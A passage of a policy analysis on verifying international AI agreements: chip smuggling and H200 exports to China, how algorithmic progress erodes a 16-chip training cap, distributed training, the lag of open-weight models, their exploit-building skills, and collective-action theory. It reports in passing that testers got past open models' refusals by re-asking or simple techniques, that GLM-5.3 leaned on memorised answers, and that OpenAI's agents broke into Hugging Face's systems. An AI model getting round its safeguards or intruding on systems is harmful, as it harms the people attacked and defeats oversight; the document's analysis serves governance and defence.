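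The biggest omission from Epoch's smuggling estimate is chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These never enter China, and renting them was generally legal when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026 (a US rule of November 2026 aims to restrict it). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. If so, rental may matter more than smuggling for efforts to deny China computing power, though it matters less for counting the chips in China.

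Evidence from AI models can't easily distinguish chips smuggled into China from chips rented in another country. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. That would show that the developers had access to the chips, but not how many there were or how the developers got access to them.

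Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000 H100e, is a problem for a training limit. That many smuggled chips could equip nine clusters of 30,000, or about 18,000 clusters of 16, a size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many are grouped in large data centres. Chinese authorities may know where many of the chips are, and if Beijing joined an agreement, it could order owners to declare them. The United States would still have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

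### The H200s that mostly stayed in Hong Kong

Forecasts of China's legal chip imports for 2026 were badly wrong, even though legal imports should be the easiest part of the supply to measure. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January the Commerce Department issued rules that capped sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, required independent testing in the United States and came with a 25% tariff.

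The prospect of H200 exports alarmed supporters of denying China advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A more moderate forecast from early in the year was that H200s would supply about 60% of the computing power China would acquire in 2026, which works out at roughly half a million chips. Huawei would supply about a quarter, and the rest would come from smuggling and from Ascend chips made illegally abroad.

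For months, few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Washington required buyers to use them inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies received about 10,000 chips each in the summer, the first substantial deliveries. These deliveries were about 5% of the 400,000 or more chips that Beijing had approved in January for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

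By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large imports to the mainland. Few could be used there. Tom's Hardware calculated that 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts, more than all of Hong Kong's data centres can supply. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason.

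CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia also disclosed $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The sales total doesn't show where the chips ended up, and it includes other chips of the H200's generation. Even if all 80,000 were H200s and reached the mainland, legal deliveries that quarter would be less than a fifth of what the forecast implied for the year.

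US export approvals were a poor guide to how many chips reached China, because Beijing was limiting imports to protect its own chip industry. An analyst who tracks H200s therefore has to distinguish between approvals, sales and deliveries. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are outside the United States, so keeping them out of mainland China now depends on Beijing's decisions as well as Washington's. They are probably among the easiest chips in the world to count, because they are in storage in a known city, but they would become harder to count if they went to the mainland in small lots. CNA's sources say that intermediaries have already shipped small quantities by indirect routes.

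### Readings that would signal lost control

No single number measures both kinds of control. The most useful indicators are below, with the latest figures and a judgement of how well anyone can measure them now. They don't account for efficiency gains, which let developers do more with each chip.

| Reading | Latest figure | Measurable now? | Sign of lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM output | About 30,000 wafers a month expected by end of 2026 | Roughly, from industry estimates | Denial: growth well ahead of the 100,000 expected by end of 2028 |
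| Huawei's yearly output | 880,000 H100e in 2026 | Roughly, from models | Denial: output rises much faster than Nvidia's |
| Price of an eight-chip H200 server in China | Over 6 million yuan in October 2026 | Yes, but from a few quotes | Denial: the price falls while legal imports stay low |
| Untracked share of world compute | About 3% smuggled to China by end of 2025 (range about 1 to 7%) | Only through models | Counting: the share grows, or the range stays this wide |
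| Size of clusters built from smuggled chips | Unknown | No | Counting: most of the chips are in small clusters |
| Advanced fabs outside any likely agreement | No reliable total | Partly: large plants are visible, but their output and ownership may not be | Counting: a fab starts up in a country that refuses inspectors |

The 3% figure covers only chips smuggled to China, so it leaves out any that go missing in other countries. It may still be too high, because an agreement that included China might recover some of the smuggled chips.

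The number of fabs outside an agreement depends mostly on who signs. If China takes part and admits inspectors, its fabs are inside, and growth in their output gives inspectors more work but doesn't make inspection unworkable. If China stays out, all its fabs are outside. A government should therefore keep two totals of outside fabs, one for each case, and watch for plans to build advanced fabs in other countries that might refuse to join.

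Better records could make the untracked share measurable. CNAS suggests that the US government require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. It also wants manufacturers to add software that lets an owner prove where a chip is. Smugglers wouldn't cooperate, but chips that stopped reporting could be counted as missing, and that count would replace the assumed detection rate. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the responsible agency had about $55 million a year to enforce its export controls.

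## Measuring how much compute a dangerous model needs

Algorithmic progress would weaken a cap on training compute every year, even if inspectors found every AI chip and no chip ever moved again. Better model designs, training procedures and data would let a secret project reach the same capability with fewer chips, until it needed only a cluster too small for inspectors to watch.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. They point out that this limit would have to fall as fast as the compute a dangerous model needs. If that compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to one within two and a half years. If it falls by a factor of 60, the limit would have to do so within eight months. Published estimates of the yearly decline cover this whole range.

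### Three estimates of the yearly rate

The lowest of the three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It compared how well each model predicted the next word in standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. It then fitted a scaling law, an equation in which a model's error falls as its number of parameters (N) and its amount of training data (D) grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. In the paper's version of the scaling law, each parameter and each piece of data counts for more each year, and the fit shows how much more.

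"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

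Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measured capability more directly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. They assumed that a model's capability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, b is the quality of its methods and k is the benefit of extra compute alone. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods.

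The average value of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of k comes from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

The factor of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The lines implied that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor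 of between 2 and 30,000 a year. A weighted average gave 57, which the author rounded to 60, while the median was 16. The author's best guess was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

One commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by setting a high starting point. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Developers also increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which is harder to correct for and means that part of the apparent progress may not carry over to other tasks.

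All three estimates also depend on figures for training compute, which companies often keep secret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the first two estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". It gives a personal guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A factor of 60 is therefore best read as a fast case, and 3 as a slow one that omits post-training.

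### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. The MIRI estimate measures this. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if developers improved their methods but never used more compute. It is harder to measure because it requires guessing how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them.

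Developers can catch up faster by using distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed about 3% of its training compute. Developers who are catching up also know that the goal is achievable, and they may know how the first team did it.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar divide in 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over two years, these declines average roughly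 7-fold and 90-fold a year.

A cap would therefore slow progress in the best models a good deal while doing much less to stop others from catching up with them. But if the cap worked and nobody had trained a dangerous model, a secret project would have no such model to learn from. The fastest estimates of catching up would then probably overstate its progress, because they apply best to capabilities that already exist.

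Secrecy may also slow smaller developers' efforts to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their best methods to themselves, although smaller developers would still close the gap eventually, as long as some progress is shared.

### How long the 16-chip limit would last

The compute a cluster can supply is its number of chips × each chip's peak operations per second × utilisation (the share of that peak the chips sustain) × time. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s supply about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

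The number of chips matches the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, lists the same limit for that draft. The other inputs are assumptions. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the cluster would deliver 2.5 times as much compute.

Now suppose that a dangerous capability costs 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. This is also an assumption, chosen to be a few times larger than the biggest training runs of 2025, because Bengio and colleagues put the growth of the most compute-intensive models at about 5 times a year. If g is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, the number of years until the capability fits on the cluster is:

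ln(5 × 10^26 / 2 × 10^23) / ln(g) = ln(2,500) / ln(g)

The same formula works for other limits:

| Limit | FLOP allowed or available | Years if g = 3 | Years if g = 6 | Years if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Cap of 10^24 | 10^24 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Sixteen H100s for a year | 2 × 10^23 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| One H100 for a year | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

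The caps in the first two rows apply to declared training, so governments could respond by lowering them. The last two rows describe training that inspectors would probably never see. Those rows give the time until a year-long run could begin, so the finished model would arrive up to a year later. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set their caps at 10^27 FLOP, which would permit this model today.

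Faster chips or better utilisation would make little difference to these results. The 2.5-fold increase from 8-bit arithmetic brings the cluster's dates forward by less than a year, whereas raising g from 3 to 60 brings them forward by more than five years.

One way to measure g is to make a forecast and check it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicts that by 29 September 2026 some model would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. The central figure is almost exactly what sixteen H100s can deliver in a year. Repeating this check every year with the same benchmarks would show directly which existing capabilities had come within reach of an unmonitored cluster.

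### Why the dates could be wrong

Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. If the dangerous capability needs ten times as much as the example assumes, the dates are later by 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.3 years at g = 6 and 0.6 years at g = 60. If it needs a tenth as much, they are earlier by the same amounts.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate they found. Another such invention could bring the date forward with little warning.

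The gains may also be smaller for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the progress that looks like steady invention could therefore come from a few old inventions that help more as developers use more compute.

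This is reassuring mainly about laptops. A 16-chip cluster that runs for a year passes 10^23 FLOP, where the extrapolated gains are already large. The extrapolation is also long, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers might respond to a lasting cap by looking for methods that suit small runs, and university laboratories already do this to some extent.

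Limits on research would lengthen the timetable if they worked. Cutting g from 3 to 1.5 would extend the 16-chip estimate from 7 years to 19.

### Whether new methods need large experiments

A cap on training might slow research even without a separate restriction on research, because researchers have to test new methods, and many that work in small models fail in large ones. If the important tests need thousands of chips, a government that controls the chips also controls much of the progress.

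*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations, although researchers still needed enough hardware to test them.

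The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on one machine with eight older chips. At the speed assumed above, sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours.

These figures probably understate how much compute the research takes. Barnett counted only published successes, so he missed failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed the methods in larger models. He also left out post-training and the private methods of closed developers. But researchers who had plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and under a cap they might manage with less.

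Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one will need about 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s by 2028, so a strict cap would restrict research more than it would have in the past. The objection is partly right, because a cap would probably slow research somewhat. But Barnett's evidence suggests that a good deal of research would continue, including some that makes the cap less effective.

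### Training across many sites

The 16-chip calculation assumes that each cluster works alone. Distributed training could join many clusters, possibly over ordinary internet links, because it lets them work separately for longer and exchange less data.

In a year, 2,500 clusters of 16 chips could supply 5 × 10^26 FLOP if they lost no efficiency in coordinating. They would cost about $1.25 billion at 2025 prices, and the chips already smuggled into China could fill several times as many clusters. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed sixfold each year (g = 6), about 70 clusters, costing around $35 million, would be enough after two years. Real clusters would lose some efficiency, so these numbers are minimums.

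A method called DiLoCo reduces how much the sites need to communicate, and one group has already trained a model, INTELLECT-1, across separate sites. Barnett also cites 2026 papers from frontier companies and smaller groups. But he still treats training a catastrophically dangerous model across small, permitted clusters as a future possibility.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the number of chips allowed in them. They could also ask internet providers to look for traffic from such training, although a skilled developer might disguise it.

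### Running models for longer

Inference scaling also weakens a cap on training compute, because it raises a model's capability after training ends. A model that complied with the cap could become dangerous if someone ran it with enough compute.

The effect could be large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the tradeoff also works in reverse, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with ten times the usual inference compute could match one trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

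No published result shows how far extra running time can make up for less training compute. If a dangerous task needs thousands of chips even to run the model, it would have to be done in large data centres that inspectors already watch. Some harmful tasks may need far fewer chips. The MIRI analysis mentions a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and inspectors who counted only training compute would miss that kind of use.

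## Measuring how quickly frontier capability spreads

A cap on training does not restrict models that anyone can already download and run on a small cluster. How quickly open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones therefore matters for a training limit, and even more for a shared testing standard, which has to identify a dangerous model before its release.

The usual measure is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

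### Computing the lag on a capability index

Measuring the overall lag between closed and open-weight models requires a general scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The lag on a given day is the time since a closed model first reached the ECI score of the best open-weight model available that day.

For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 had set the record for closed models at 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first to exceed 151.6 on 18 November, with 153.5. The lag was therefore five months when Kimi was released, and it grew by a day for each day without a better open model.

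In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its time and remained level until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 index points. These two figures don't agree, because the best score on the index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which makes 8 points nearly seven months of progress. Epoch compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

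Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably weaker can still count as level. The gap in points doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it is just the difference between the two best estimates.

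The measured lag depends on whether ties count. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 154.2, and stronger models overtook it on 5 February 2026. If Kimi K2.6 counted as tied with it, the lag in April would fall from five months to less than two and a half. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag for the whole period rose from four months to six, close to the seven that the points imply.

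Six or seven months is the better single estimate, but four months is more useful to a government preparing for a dangerous release because it is closer to the earliest date consistent with the data.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The earlier interval easily includes four months, and Epoch also switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

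### Measures that show a larger gap

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. The owners of private benchmarks keep the questions secret. By mid-2026, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The private set includes WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unfamiliar machine-learning problems.

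That comparison uses a series of score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, instead of an index. It measures how much later the first open model reached each level than the first closed model did. On both sets the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has widened since.

The private figure could be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty set-up at the host lowers those models' scores. Closed developers have also had some exposure to supposedly private questions. But these problems would have to be large to account for a gap nearly twice as wide.

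Results on cyber tasks fall in between. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

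AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The summary omits the weakest result, which came from the simulated network, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that hadn't led the field. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

By October, Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly in photographs.

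| Measure | Open models trail by | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, ties count as catching up | 3.5 months | January 2023 to October 2025 |
| ECI, ties count as catching up | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| ECI, open model must score higher | 6 months | January to May 2026 |
| ECI, 8 points at 14 points a year | 7 months | January to May 2026 |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Mid-2026 |
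| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Mid-2026 |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |

Analysts can say with some confidence that the lag is between four and ten months, but not yet whether it is growing. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed, while the private benchmarks showed a widening gap over the same period. Both could be true, since open developers may have concentrated on coding and security.

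### Benchmark tuning and distillation

Developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which probably explains part of the gap between public and private results. Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, and warns that its index may therefore understate the lag.

Developers' own announcements warrant even more caution. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it claimed scores competitive with the leading American systems, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Later tests confirmed this for some tasks, but Epoch placed the model half a year behind on cyber skills overall.

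Distillation could explain both why open models follow so closely and why they are weaker in some areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. The accusation comes from one side of a commercial and political rivalry, but it fits Kimi K3's uneven results. The model does well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on a test of building working cyberattacks, against 76% for the leading American models.

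The suggested explanation is that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks. A developer that collected millions of answers from Anthropic's models would get plenty of ordinary programming but very little about breaking into computers, so its own model, trained on those answers, would learn only the programming.

If so, closed developers could keep some dangerous skills from spreading by filtering what their models produce. But this may not work for long. GLM-5.3 showed much stronger cyber skills than Kimi K3 about a month later, so Z.ai either developed those skills itself or found training data that the filters didn't block. Kimi K3's weakness may also have a simpler cause, such as Moonshot giving less attention to security tasks.

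What the lag means for an agreement depends on how much open developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, they can follow the frontier closely but can't easily pass it, and a halt by the closed developers would soon slow everyone. If they mostly make their own discoveries, such a halt would let them catch up within months and then take the lead. The lag looks the same in both cases, so a government can't use it to tell which one it faces.

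### Why parity is the wrong threshold

Open models could gain every dangerous capability without ever reaching parity, the point at which an open model equals the best closed one. If they always stayed seven months behind, they would still gain each capability seven months after a closed model first had it. Parity is therefore the wrong measure for most agreements, though arguments about open models often focus on it.

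If a closed model first reaches some dangerous level of capability at time t, and the lag for that capability is L, a downloadable model reaches the same level at about t + L. Doubling L from four months to eight only delays this by four months. The shortest lag across developers matters more than the average, because only one developer has to publish such a model.

The date matters because nobody can undo a release. As AISI points out, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse or fix the safeguards. AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested did little to hinder its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got around the refusals mostly by asking again.

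The spread this indicator measures goes only one way. Even if the lag grew to two years, every model already released would still be available. The same abilities also become easier to run as engineers fit them into smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

One could reasonably object that a fixed level of capability becomes less dangerous over time, because the lag gives defenders a head start. In cybersecurity, they can use it to repair the flaws that the next open model would find. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face,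 a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a reply to this from a critic of such releases, who says that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The value of the head start therefore depends on the danger. It is worth a lot for browsers that update themselves, less for old hospital equipment, and perhaps very little for a biological weapon, where there may be no flaw to patch. An analyst should set the dangerous level of capability separately for each kind of harm and adjust it when defences improve.

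The lag, L, also determines when governments have to start work on a testing standard. If the standard takes T months to set up and must be in force before the first dangerous open release, work has to begin T − L months before any closed model reaches the dangerous level. If setup takes two years and the lag is six months, work has to begin 18 months before that point, and a government that waited for a closed model to demonstrate the danger would be 18 months late.

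### A capability first shown in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. If open models follow with AISI's lag of four to seven months, one with this ability should appear between August and November 2026. With Epoch's lag of six to seven months, it should appear in October or November.

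Kimi K3 was an early candidate. Moonshot unveiled it on 16 July, and TechInformed confirms that the company later released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

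GLM-5.3 did much better. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai unveiled the model on 14 August and published the weights after two weeks of safety checks with outside security partners. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance. On this benchmark, an open model therefore matched Mythos Preview's April result by about the end of August. That is at the early end of the forecast based on AISI's lag estimate and earlier than the forecast based on Epoch's.

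Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but other testers partly support its finding. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

However, some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may be memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found memorised code had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined in one test. Memorised code is less help against unpublished flaws. Yet Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for unknown flaws, and it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

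Longer attacks are still harder for open models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, the previous version and only about two months older, completed none.

How quickly a capability appears to spread also depends on what counts as having it. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. A one-in-ten success rate is too low for a customer who wants reliable software, but an attacker can try again, at least where failed attempts don't raise an alarm, as they didn't in this simulation. Since releasing open weights is permanent, a threshold for them should use the first repeatable success rather than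 average performance.

GLM-5.3 was still behind the newest closed models when its weights came out, but anyone could now download a model with roughly the exploit-building skill that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in April. A government waiting for open models to match closed ones would not yet have acted. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

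Z.ai voluntarily allowed two weeks for private checks before the release, which was the closest thing to a testing standard in this case. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web.

### Counting developers and countries near the frontier

The lag measures how far behind the best open model is. Anyone designing a testing standard also needs to know how many developers it must cover, and counting "frontier developers" requires a rule for who qualifies.

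One workable rule is to count the developers whose best-scoring model, open or closed, is within a fixed number of points of the top score. In the index table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the top score was 159.4, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Each developer's country is the one Epoch lists.

| Greatest distance from the top | Approximate time behind | Developers (at least) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
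| 4 points | 3 months | 3: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | 1 |
| 5 points | 4 months | 4: the above and Meta | 1 |
| 8 points | 7 months | 5: the above and Moonshot | 2 |
| 10 points | 9 months | 7: the above, Alibaba and Z.ai | 2 |
| 14 points | 12 months | 9: the above, xAI and DeepSeek | 2 |

The count triples between the strictest rule and the loosest, and China appears only when the distance reaches 8 points. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue either that a few American companies could settle the matter among themselves, by choosing 4 or 5 points, or that control was already lost, by choosing 14.

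These are minimum figures because Epoch scores only models with enough benchmark results. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April but had no score in the table, so the figures here use a DeepSeek model from December 2025. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so Moonshot could have been almost level with the leader or 11 points behind. Unreleased models don't appear in the table.

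Even the number of countries depends on how Epoch assigns developers to them. Epoch's October 2025 table listed Google DeepMind under both the United Kingdom and the United States, while the May 2026 table lists it under only the United States. Under the earlier convention, every count of countries would be one higher.

How far behind the frontier to look depends on the agreement. If a testing standard takes a year to set up, a developer that is 14 points behind today and improves as fast as the leaders will reach today's frontier by the time the standard takes effect. The standard would therefore have to cover at least nine developers, which may complicate the bargaining. An agreement about the next model to advance the frontier could start with the three or four leading developers.

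Assessing a rule on open releases requires counting the developers of open-weight models separately. At least four developers had an open-weight model within 14 points of the top in May 2026: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All four are Chinese. OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss-120b, was nearly 19 points behind. An American rule on publishing weights would therefore not have covered the most capable open models, and a standard meant to cover them would have needed the Chinese government's agreement.

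## Judging whether more actors make agreement harder

In May 2026 at least nine developers were within about a year of the best models, and all nine were based in the United States or China. An agreement among the companies would have nine parties, while an agreement between their governments would have two. Having fewer parties makes an agreement easier to hold together only under certain conditions, according to the theory of collective action, which studies when people or states will contribute to a benefit they share.

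### The case that numbers hurt

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to do less for their common interests than small ones. A member who contributes bears the full burden of doing so but gets only part of the benefit, and that part usually shrinks as the group grows. In a larger group, the others are also less likely to notice a member who contributes nothing, and organising takes more work.

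Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) applied similar reasoning to states, which have no world government to enforce their promises. With more states, each has more partners to watch, and the chance rises that at least one will break the agreement for domestic reasons. Two countries can retaliate directly against each other, but punishment is harder in a large group, where each member may prefer to leave it to others and withdrawing cooperation also hurts the members who complied.

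The risk that at least one party violates an agreement rises with the number of parties. If each party has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is about 90% with two parties (0.95²) and 60% with ten (0.95¹⁰). On average, the first violation comes after about ten years with two parties and two and a half years with ten. For ten parties to be as reliable as two, each would need about a 99% chance of complying each year.

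This calculation assumes that a single violation ends the agreement. If the ten-party agreement can survive one violator, the probability that it holds in a given year rises from 0.60 to 0.91, slightly higher than for the two-party agreement. The calculation also assumes that governments act independently, but real ones don't. If they tend to comply or cheat together, the chance that all ten comply is higher than 0.60.

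### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

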